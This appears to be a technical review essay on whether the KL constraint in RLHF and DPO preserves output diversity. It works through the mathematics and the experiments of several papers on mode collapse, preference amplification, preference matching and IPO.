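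A language model's output layer already gives every token a positive probability, so full support is a weak guarantee. A lower bound on each response's probability is more useful. If the rewards span a range $R$, the optimum gives each response at least $\exp(-R/\beta)$ times its reference probability. For $R = 1$, that factor is 0.37 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.00005 with $\beta = 0.1$.

Only the ratio $r/\beta$ matters, so multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten. Knowing $\beta$ therefore helps little in predicting variety unless one also knows the scale of the rewards. In DPO the labels set that scale through the Bradley–Terry model. If labellers prefer one response to another 73% of the time, the implied reward gap is 1, and at 99% it is 4.6. The same $\beta$ therefore preserves less variety where labellers agree more.

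### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

Korbak and colleagues read the formula for the optimum as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the evidence about which responses are good, and the optimum is the posterior. Maximising the constrained objective means minimising the reverse KL divergence from the trained model to this posterior, as the derivation of DPO showed. Statisticians call this variational inference, the search for the closest available approximation to a posterior.

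This reading explains why one might expect the constraint to preserve variety except where the preference requires its loss. A posterior changes the ratio between two responses only when the evidence favours one over the other, so responses with equal rewards keep the proportions they had under the reference model. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never swear, whose developers could define the target by removing every response that contains a curse and rescaling the rest. If the first of the three responses contained a curse, the target would be 0, 0.6 and 0.4, with the remaining two still in the ratio of 3 to 2.

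One objection is that people want only the best output in tasks such as translation or summarisation. Korbak and colleagues reply that a full distribution can be used to measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most likely output is often poor. Methods that draw on many samples, such as majority voting, can do better.

They also argue that RLHF succeeds because of the divergence term, not reward maximisation. Without that term, reward maximisation leads to degenerate text. Generative Distributional Control minimises a divergence from a target distribution and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, yet it performs about as well as penalised reinforcement learning. But it minimises forward KL, so its success supports having a distribution as the target more than it supports the reverse KL used in RLHF and DPO.

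A posterior can also be narrow. Setting $\beta$ to 0.1 raises $\exp(r)$ to the tenth power, which amounts to counting the same evidence ten times. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives limited guidance on choosing hyperparameters, and $\beta$ is the hyperparameter that controls how narrow the posterior is.

In their framework, variety can disappear because developers define a target that is too narrow or because training fails to approximate a target that is broad enough. The full-support argument concerns only the target.

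### Expected reward as the source of collapse

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the loss of variety to the reward term, by following the course of training as well as its end point. They consider a model that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes, with one adjustable score per outcome, and apply exact gradient ascent to the expected reward. Let $p_i$ be the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ its advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's current average reward. Then

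$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Each outcome's update is scaled by its probability, so a common outcome gains more than a rare one with the same advantage. Suppose the three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 1. The average reward under the reference model is 0.5, so the second and third responses each have an advantage of 0.5. Their terms in the equation are 0.15 and 0.10, so the second response becomes more likely relative to the third, although the two are equally good. The optimum with a KL penalty keeps these two responses in their original ratio of 3 to 2 at every value of $\beta$.

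The paper overstates the speed of this process. Sinha and colleagues describe exponential growth in the ratio, but advantages shrink as the average reward approaches the maximum, so the drift slows under exact gradient ascent. An outcome that takes an early lead can also lose it, because its advantage turns negative once the average reward exceeds that outcome's reward.

Sinha and colleagues write that the KL penalty "merely opposes this pressure" and needs careful tuning. Korbak and colleagues judge it more favourably, but the mathematics is compatible with both views. With the penalty included, the effective reward of a response is $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which at the optimum has the same value for every response. In the example with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and $\beta = 1$, that value is 0.43. All advantages are then zero, so the feedback has no differences to amplify.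 The penalty therefore creates an equilibrium short of collapse for any positive $\beta$, but with $\beta = 0.1$ that equilibrium has 99% of the probability on one response.

Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which removes the feedback and makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. They tested this on a grid with several equally rewarded regions, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares a batch of samples with one another. In two dimensions, ordinary GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while the modified version covered all of them and reduced the distance to the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions the improvement was smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. Ordinary GRPO collapsed even though all the runs included an entropy bonus, which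 suggests that such a bonus has to be large enough to work. The experiment did not test a KL penalty towards a pretrained model.

Some developers use both a KL penalty and a separate entropy bonus. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train one model to insert errors into mathematical solutions and another to detect them, and apply both terms to each model, partly to avoid mode collapse. A stronger KL penalty moves the optimum towards the reference model, however narrow that model is, while an entropy bonus moves it towards a uniform distribution.

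The feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe does not apply directly to DPO. In a model with one score per response, a DPO step raises the score of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one by the same amount, and this amount is not multiplied by the current probability of either response. If DPO reduces variety, the cause must be its target, its data or its behaviour on responses outside the data.

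### DPO's original experiments

The DPO paper's experiments show how much reward the method gains for a given divergence from the reference model. In the most controlled experiment, a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on film reviews had to continue the opening of a review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the true reward, so Rafailov and colleagues could measure the objective directly. They made 22 training runs across several methods, including DPO with $\beta$ at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. The main comparison was with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, with target KL values between 3 and 12. After every 100 training steps, they recorded the average reward and the reverse KL from the reference model.

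DPO obtained more reward than PPO at every level of KL, even when PPO had access to the true reward. This is good evidence that DPO can optimise the constrained objective when the labels come from a known reward, but it is not evidence about variety, because models with the same KL can differ in entropy. In the three-response example, the probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 have a reverse KL of 0.20 from the reference model and the same entropy as 1.9 equally likely responses. The probabilities 0.25, 0.3 and 0.45 have almost the same KL, 0.19, but the same entropy as 2.9 equally likely responses.

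A very small KL does limit the loss of variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to one prompt are identical. It proves that the collision probabilities of any two distributions differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence between them. The paper applies this result to SFT, but the bound holds in either direction of KL, so it also applies to a trained model and its reference model. The reference model in the example has a collision probability of 0.38, so a model at a KL of 0.01 must have a collision probability between 0.28 and 0.48. Once the KL reaches 1, the bound excludes nothing, because a collision probability cannot exceed 1, and the target KL values in the PPO runs were all at least 3.

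Rafailov and colleagues trained models on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with ones written by people. At a sampling temperature of 0, where a model gives the same summary every time, DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO won 57%, its best result at any temperature tested. As the temperature rose towards 1, DPO's win rate held up much better than PPO's, which could fall to the level of the untuned base model.

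That stability has two possible explanations. DPO may have learned many good summaries for each post, so that sampling more randomly did little harm. Or its distribution may have become so concentrated that a temperature of 1 still produced nearly the same summary. Comparing several samples per post would have distinguished these explanations, but Rafailov and colleagues reported only win rates. They also barely tuned $\beta$ on this task, so the results do not show how the constraint affected quality.

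Their other tests also measured only quality. On news articles, which were absent from the preference data, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries in 36% of comparisons at temperature 0, and PPO's did so in 26%. In dialogue, DPO did about as well as using a reward model to choose the best of 128 samples.

### Tests of diversity under PPO

Kirk and colleagues ran the main experiment on whether the constraint preserves variety, but they trained their models with PPO, not DPO. For summarisation, they fine-tuned the pretrained LLaMA 7B model on Reddit summaries, fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons, and ran PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.05. For instruction following, they used existing SFT and RLHF models built on the same base.

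On summarisation, per-input diversity fell in both wording and meaning, but the measure of logical disagreement did not differ meaningfully. Kirk and colleagues report exact scores for five sizes of a second model family, OPT. The table gives the scores for the largest, which has 6.7 billion parameters.

| Measure | SFT | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, sixteen summaries of one post | 0.79 | 0.07 |
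| Meaning, sixteen summaries of one post | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Wording, one summary of each post | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning, one summary of each post | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Sixteen copies of one summary would have a wording score of about 0.06, so the RLHF model gave almost the same summary of a post each time. It still wrote different summaries of different posts. The four smaller OPT models also lost most of their per-input diversity, with wording scores between 0.13 and 0.16 after RLHF. A KL penalty at a standard setting preserved only a small part of the SFT model's variety on this task.

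The instruction-following models showed no meaningful difference in diversity, but this is weak evidence that RLHF preserves variety in that task. Kirk and colleagues describe these experiments as initial and suspect that their measures work better on short outputs than on long ones. RLHF also lengthened the responses, which distorts most of the diversity scores.

They then varied the KL coefficient on the summarisation task, using 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. Per-input diversity fell as the coefficient rose, and performance generally worsened. If the constraint preserved variety, a larger coefficient should have raised diversity by bringing the model closer to the SFT model.

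This result contradicts the simplest version of the view, but not the mathematics behind it. With a large enough coefficient, the optimum is the SFT model, so the trend must eventually reverse if training finds the optimum. Variety at the optimum does not always rise with $\beta$. In the table of optima, increasing $\beta$ beyond 1 lowers the equivalent number of responses from 3.0 towards 2.8. But that decline stops at the reference model's level, whereas Kirk and colleagues' models were already far less varied than the SFT model and became even less so. A more likely explanation is that PPO did not reach the optimum of the penalised objective, but the experiment does not establish this. It also lacked a run with no penalty, so it cannot show whether the penalty preserved some variety that pure reward maximisation would have destroyed.

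Whether this result applies to DPO depends on why diversity fell. If the cause was the way PPO estimates and optimises the penalty, the result has little bearing on DPO, which has no explicit penalty to estimate. If the cause was the constrained objective, DPO may share the problem, since the two methods have the same optimum under ideal conditions. Training DPO models at several values of $\beta$ and comparing repeated responses to the same prompts would test this directly. Rafailov and colleagues varied $\beta$ over a hundredfold range in their sentiment runs, but recorded only reward and KL.

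## The view that the constraint itself concentrates outputs

The optimum of the penalised objective gives every response some probability, but for many responses that probability is too small to matter. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue from this optimum that the KL constraint reduces diversity, because it leads RLHF and DPO to give majority preferences far more weight than their share of the population. Their argument concerns the target of training, so better optimisation would not remove the problem.

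### One coefficient with two functions

With the KL constraint split into its entropy and cross-entropy terms, the RLHF objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] + \beta H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Because both terms have the weight $\beta$, a developer who wants more entropy must also accept a closer tie to the reference model.

Juneja and colleagues split the constraint in the same way but reach the opposite conclusion, because they treat any nonzero probability as ruling out collapse.

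### How the optimum amplifies a majority

Suppose that a share $p$ of labels prefer response $y$ to response $y'$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward is then the logarithm of the odds, $r(y) - r(y') = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$. The optimum multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and the normalising constant cancels when one response's probability is divided by the other's:

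$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')} \left( \frac{p}{1-p} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

Slocum and colleagues write this as $\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$. They report that developers typically choose a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the preference odds to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows the optimal probability of the preferred response when the reference model gives both responses the same probability.

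| Share of labels preferring the response | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | effectively 100% |

An 80% preference means odds of 4 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds become $4^{10}$ to 1, or about a million to 1, so the response that 20% of labels favour would appear about once in a million samples.

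The effect can be stronger with more than two options. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the other three answers receive 20%, 15% and 10%. They extend the formula with the Plackett–Luce model, a generalisation of Bradley–Terry in which the share of people who like a response best is proportional to $\exp(r)$. With equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 0.1$, the leading answer gets a probability of 99.996%. In a two-way choice, an answer with 55% support would get only 88%, because its closest rival would have 45% support instead of 20%.

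These figures hold only if the reference model gives both responses the same probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, a 55% preference multiplies the preferred response's odds by 7.4. If the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 10% and the other 90%, the preferred response's probability at the optimum is 45%, so the majority's choice is still less likely than the alternative.

For long responses, the reference odds can be much more extreme than that. If each token has probability 0.8, a 200-token response is about 5 billion times less likely than a 100-token one, which outweighs the factor of a million from an 80% preference. The formula is therefore easier to apply to opinions than to individual texts. If all responses expressing one view have the same reward, and all responses expressing the opposite view have another, the formula holds for the total probability of each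 view.

### The claim about synonyms

Slocum and colleagues extend the argument from opinions to wording. They write that if a person has no strong preference between two synonyms, the preference data will look roughly uniform, but the optimal model will use one of the words nearly all the time.

The formula contradicts this for a person who is truly indifferent. At $p = 0.5$ the odds are 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1, so at the optimum the two words keep their reference-model proportions at every value of $\beta$. A slight preference has a moderate effect at $\beta = 0.1$, where 51% becomes 60%. At that value, about 61% of labels would have to favour a word for it to appear 99% of the time. At $\beta = 0.01$, just over 51% would be enough, so the claim holds for near-ties only at the lower end of the paper's range of $\beta$.

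Errors in estimating the preference could make the claim partly true. If 100 labels come from people who are indifferent between two words, a split of 55 to 45 is unremarkable. A model that fitted this split exactly with $\beta = 0.1$ would use the word with 55 labels 88% of the time. In that case, the optimum amplifies sampling error, since there is no majority preference.

As large-scale support, Slocum and colleagues cite a study showing that words ChatGPT favours became far more common in academic writing after its release. This is evidence that language models overuse some words, but not that the KL constraint is the reason. Labellers may have preferred those words, or the model may already have used them often before preference training.

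### Separate weights for entropy and the reference

Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which gives the two parts of the constraint separate weights:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The weight $\alpha$ rewards entropy, while $\beta$ now controls only the pull towards the reference model. Setting $\alpha = \beta$ restores the ordinary objective. When $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, the method is equivalent to the ordinary constraint plus an entropy bonus with weight $\alpha - \beta$. The optimum is

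$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha} \exp\big(r(y)/\alpha\big)$$

so for two responses the preference odds are raised to the power $1/\alpha$ and the reference odds to the power $\beta/\alpha$. Some intermediate steps in the paper's proof have the wrong sign, but the final formula is correct.

The same substitution that produced DPO gives a loss on preference pairs:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left( \alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)} \right)$$

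Setting $\alpha = 1$ leaves preferences unamplified. Slocum and colleagues describe the result as proportional representation, weighted by the reference model as a prior. It is exactly proportional only if the reference model gives the responses equal probability or $\beta$ is zero. In the table below, 80% of labels prefer one response, and the reference model favours either that response or the other by 9 to 1. The last two columns give the optimal probability of the preferred response.

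| Objective | Reference favours the other response | Reference favours the preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| KL constraint, $\beta = 0.1$ | 99.999% | over 99.9999% |
| KL constraint, $\beta = 0.39$ | 80% | 99.7% |
| KL constraint, $\beta = 1$ | 31% | 97% |
| Soft Preference Learning, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ | 76% | 83% |
| Soft Preference Learning, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 80% | 80% |

For some value of $\beta$, the ordinary constraint happens to match the 80% share in one column, but the same $\beta$ gives a share far from 80% in the other. Soft Preference Learning stays close to 80% in both because it raises the reference odds of 9 to the power 0.1, which reduces them to about 1.25.

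For a fixed $\beta$, the new optimum is the DPO optimum with every response's probability raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$ and rescaled. Slocum and colleagues therefore compare $\alpha/\beta$ to a sampling temperature that acts on whole responses. Ordinary temperature acts on one token at a time and can change which response is most likely, whereas the new method preserves the ranking of responses.

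A high $\alpha$ also flattens the difference between fluent and garbled text. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a garbled response that was a million times less likely than a fluent one under the reference model becomes only four times less likely if the two have the same reward. Garbled strings vastly outnumber fluent ones, so the reward has to exclude them. Slocum and colleagues got the best results with $\alpha$ between $\beta$ and 1. They suggest that overweighting the majority somewhat is useful when disagreement in the labels is only noise.

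### Preference collapse and matching regularisation

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, had already proposed the more radical change of removing the reference model from the target. They define a preference-matching model as one that gives each response $y$ a probability of $\exp(r(y))$ divided by the sum of $\exp(r)$ over all responses, so that each response appears in proportion to the share of people who like it best. They want this only for prompts without a single correct answer.

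To find a penalty that leads to this target, they consider any regulariser $R(\pi_i)$ that depends on a response's own probability, and maximise $\sum_i \pi_i (r_i + R(\pi_i))$. At the maximum, $r_i$ plus the derivative of $\pi_i R(\pi_i)$ must have the same value for every response. The target requires $r_i$ to equal $\log \pi_i$ plus a constant, so the derivative must equal $-\log \pi_i$ plus a constant. Integrating gives

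$$R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The two constants each add a fixed amount to the objective, so they do not affect the optimum. This leaves an entropy bonus with a weight of 1, which is Soft Preference Learning with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. The KL constraint leads to the same target only when $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model is uniform. Xiao and colleagues show that the reference model's bias also remains under other f-divergences, the family of distance measures that includes both directions of KL.

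Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which the trained model virtually disregards minority preferences. They trace it to a lopsided reference model, while Slocum and colleagues trace such an outcome to a small $\beta$. A lopsided reference model can also override a majority. With $\beta = 1$, if the reference model favours one of two responses by 99 to 1, the trained model gives that response a probability of 96% even when only 20% of labels prefer it.

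To support this view, Xiao and colleagues generated two responses to each prompt and computed the probability of each relative to the other under the reference model. For Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, most of these relative probabilities were close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were spread more evenly. But two long texts usually have very different probabilities even under a model with varied output, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length contribute. A view can be common even if each text that expresses it is rare, so a large difference in probability between two texts does not show that a view is missing from the model's output.

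Training with pure preference matching made the smaller model, OPT-1.3B, produce unreadable text, with a perplexity of 2,344 compared with about 7 under the KL constraint. Perplexity measures how unpredictable each token is on average, and fluent text has a low value. Xiao and colleagues suggest that nearly all possible strings are meaningless and that the reward model may not score them reliably. They therefore introduced a conditional version, which applies the entropy bonus to responses to which the reference model assigns a high enough probability and keeps the ordinary penalty for the rest.

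They trained both models with PPO on a public dataset of human preferences and tested them on 12,500 prompts. Their measure, preference-matching divergence, is the KL divergence between the trained model's relative probabilities for two responses and the reward model's preferences. It is 0 for a perfect match. The conditional version reduced the divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B with $\beta = 1$, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B with $\beta = 0.1$.

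Although the match improved, measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79 in the same Llama-2-7B comparison, and it was lower than under the KL constraint in every setting tested. The average response also grew from 108 to 254 tokens. If the entropy values are averages per token, as their small size suggests, whole responses may have become more varied even though each token became more predictable. The experiment therefore supports the claim about matching the reward model but leaves the effect on output diversity unclear.

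For Llama-2-7B under the KL constraint, the divergence rose from 1.53 to 2.23 as $\beta$ rose from 0.1 to 1. However, Xiao and colleagues also divided the reward in the target by $\beta$, so the target changed with each value of $\beta$. The figures therefore do not show whether a stronger constraint helps or hurts agreement with a fixed set of preferences.

### The mode-seeking explanation

A more common explanation for the loss of diversity is that reverse KL is mode-seeking. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, uses this property to explain how a model can settle on a few kinds of answer with little penalty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also calls reverse KL mode-seeking, but argues that it can help a model retain earlier knowledge, because training can shift one kind of output towards the new task without disturbing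 the others. We therefore cannot conclude that diversity will be lost just because reverse KL is described as mode-seeking.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, trace the usual intuition to the example of fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. Minimising reverse KL places the curve over one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it over both, because a bell curve cannot have two peaks. A flexible model can reproduce the whole distribution, and then both directions of KL have the same minimum. *ARMOR* cites GX-Chen and colleagues in support of the mode-seeking explanation, although they argue that this explanation does not transfer simply to reinforcement learning.

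Training with a reverse KL penalty does minimise a reverse KL divergence, but the distribution it approaches is the optimum $\pi^*$, which already includes the reward. If $\pi^*$ has several peaks, a flexible and well-trained model will have them too. If $\pi^*$ has one peak, successful training produces a concentrated model. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore look at the target itself, through the ratio between any two responses:

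$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

This becomes the amplification formula when the reward difference is the logarithm of the preference odds. In reinforcement learning, the reward can come from any source and $\beta$ is often smaller than in DPO. With $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues call a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward response about $10^{43}$ times as likely as an alternative that was equally probable under the reference model.

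If one response has a higher reward and another has a higher reference probability, exactly one value of $\beta$ makes them equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 100 possible outputs, including two groups of good ones. The formula predicted that the preference between the groups would switch at $\beta \approx 0.132$, and the trained model's preference switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

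Under forward KL, the target is instead $\beta \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) / (\Lambda - r(y))$, where $\Lambda$ is a constant above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. This target also becomes concentrated when $\beta$ is small. In the running example, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, the highest-reward response gets 89% of the probability at $\beta = 0.1$ and 99% at $\beta = 0.01$. Under reverse KL, it gets 99% and effectively 100% at the same values of $\beta$.

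The direction of the KL penalty therefore affects how quickly the target narrows. As $\beta$ falls, the probabilities of the worse responses shrink roughly in proportion to $\beta$ under forward KL, but exponentially in $1/\beta$ under reverse KL. The 2025 version of the paper plays down the type of KL, while the published version, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, lists it with the reward, the reference model and the strength of the penalty as the four factors that together define the target. In tests on a small mathematical reasoning model, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better results with reverse KL and suggests that forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful.

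### Equal rewards and a change to the reward

A mathematics checker usually gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0. Correct answers therefore keep the same proportions to one another as in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a route to collapse, because a correct answer that was rare relative to another stays so. *SAGE* (2026) similarly argues that training with reverse KL systematically neglects rare but correct solutions.

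That description is too strong for the optimum. Suppose the reference model gives a wrong answer 90% of the time, one correct solution 9% of the time, and another correct solution with the same reward 1% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum almost eliminates the wrong answer and gives the correct solutions 90% and 10%. The rarer solution becomes ten times as common, though the other is still nine times as likely. When correct answers have equal rewards, the optimum concentrates on some of them only if the reference model already does.

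To change these proportions, GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the reward, in a method they call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It first selects the responses whose reward is at or above a threshold and takes the one that the reference model considers most likely as an anchor, $z$. Each selected response then receives the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

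The additional reward exactly offsets the lower reference probability, so all selected responses are equally likely in the new target. The additional reward can be small. If the last two responses in the running example both have a reward of 1, raising the reward of the last one to 1.04 makes them equally likely at $\beta = 0.1$.

In the simplest test on a language model, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded any correctly formatted answer. With ordinary rewards, all but one of the successful runs ended up giving only one number, across several values of $\beta$. In most of them that number was 1, which the base model preferred. With MARA, many runs gave both numbers about equally often.

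The collapsed runs don't fit the paper's explanation well. Since 1 and 2 had the same reward, the target kept the base model's proportions and could not have favoured 2 over 1, so the runs that settled on 2 must have missed the target. The feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe, in which an answer receives larger updates as it becomes more common, explains those runs more naturally, and perhaps many of the others.

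GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a separate reward model and compared MARA with two ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). They evaluated ten responses to each creative prompt. The distinct-responses column gives the average number of functionally different answers among the ten.

| Model | Reward on test prompts | Diversity of wording | Diversity of meaning | Distinct responses |
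|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

MARA improved the reward and the variety of wording, but diversity of meaning stayed below the base model's level. The standard errors for the number of distinct responses are about 0.25, so only the forward KL version shows a noticeable gain on that measure. In a drug-discovery task limited to 10,000 reward evaluations, MARA found 6,834 different high-scoring molecules on average, compared with 6,569 for the standard method, but MARA's molecules were not more varied in structure. Giving every good response equal probability does not guarantee varied content, because many of those responses may be near-duplicates.

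### A weak constraint or the wrong constraint

The obvious objection to Slocum and colleagues is that outputs become more concentrated as $\beta$ falls. With no constraint, even a response preferred only 51% of the time would receive all the probability. On this reasoning, the constraint limits concentration, and developers have made it too weak. Sinha and colleagues, who attribute the pressure towards concentration to reward maximisation itself, consider weak regularisation an incomplete explanation.

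In reply, one can point to the logarithm of the amplification formula:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')} + \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The reference model's log-odds always have a weight of 1, and $\beta$ changes only the weight of the preferences. No value of $\beta$ gives proportional representation, which would need a weight of 0 on the reference model and 1 on the preferences. A larger $\beta$ increases entropy only by moving the model back towards the reference distribution, including any bias it has. In Soft Preference Learning, the two weights are $\beta/\alpha$ and $1/\alpha$, so a developer can reduce the amplification and the reference model's influence together.

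This reply is convincing for proportional representation, but less so for variety in general. A large $\beta$ preserves whatever variety the reference model has, although the model then learns less from the preferences. Separating the weights does not help by itself. An $\alpha$ of 0.1 amplifies preferences exactly as much as a $\beta$ of 0.1 does in DPO, and GX-Chen and colleagues note that an entropy bonus alone has the same exponential sensitivity to reward. The weight on entropy has to be large relative to the differences in reward, whichever method is used.

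The mathematics thus does not establish that the constraint causes collapse, but it does show that the target is often far more concentrated than the preferences behind it at common values of $\beta$, and that raising $\beta$ to correct this also pulls the policy closer to the reference model. It is harder to judge from the experiments whether this limitation matters in practice, because Slocum and colleagues trained all their DPO and Soft Preference Learning models with $\beta = 0.1$ and so did not test whether DPO with a larger $\beta$ would have done as well.

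## The view that the constraint is too weak as trained

The KL-constrained optimum matters for output diversity only if training approaches it. Several groups argue that DPO can end up far from it, because the loss contains the constraint only through log-ratios on the responses in the dataset. They argue that these log-ratios can become unbounded when the labels always favour the same response in a pair, and that the loss does not limit how the probabilities of other responses change.

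### When every label favours the same response

For a preference pair, let $h$ be the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, so that the margin in the DPO loss is $\beta h$. If every label favours the same response, the average loss on the pair is

$$-\log \sigma(\beta h) = \log\big(1 + e^{-\beta h}\big)$$

For every positive $\beta$, the loss falls as $h$ grows and approaches zero only as $h$ goes to infinity. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller $h$ is enough to reach a given loss, but the loss still has no minimum at any finite $h$.

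Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, reach the same conclusion from the formula for the optimal policy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that always beats another must have an infinitely higher reward. The optimal policy therefore gives the losing response zero probability, however large the weight on the KL constraint.

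Labels can be one-sided even when people disagree. Suppose 80% of people would prefer one of two responses. With $\beta = 0.1$, the correct value of $h$ is 13.9. If only three people label the pair, there is a 51% chance that all three favour the more popular response, and the best fit to their labels is then an infinite $h$. If only one person labels it, the labels are always one-sided. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that this is often the case in real datasets.

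RLHF starts from the same labels, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that it is more robust because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. Song and colleagues prove a corresponding bound, which DPO lacks. If the reward model's outputs lie between $-R$ and $R$, the reverse KL of the RLHF optimum is at most $2R/\beta$. This is because the reference model incurs no penalty and no other model can gain more than $2R$ in reward over it, so the optimum's penalty, $\beta$ times its reverse KL, cannot exceed $2R$.

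Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose an alternative called identity preference optimisation (IPO). It maximises the probability that labellers prefer the model's response, whereas DPO in effect maximises the log-odds:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[p(y \succ y')\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution that generated the responses in the dataset. A probability cannot exceed 1, so even a response that always wins has a limited advantage. Solving for the optimum and taking differences between log-ratios, much as in the derivation of DPO, leads to a squared loss on each pair:

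$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, this loss is lowest at $h = 5$ and rises for larger $h$. If a share $p$ of the labels on a pair favour one response, the average IPO loss is lowest at $h = (2p-1)/(2\beta)$, while the average DPO loss is lowest at $h = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The table compares these two minima for $\beta = 0.1$.

| Share of labels favouring the response | Best $h$ under DPO | Best $h$ under IPO |
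|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 60% | 4.1 | 1 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5 |

When two responses are equally likely under the reference model and every label favours the first, DPO moves towards giving the first response all the probability at every value of $\beta$. The IPO optimum gives it 99.3% with $\beta = 0.1$, 62% with $\beta = 1$ and 51% with $\beta = 10$. With IPO, $\beta$ therefore controls the distance from the reference model again, but at a typical $\beta$ the result can still be almost as concentrated as under DPO.

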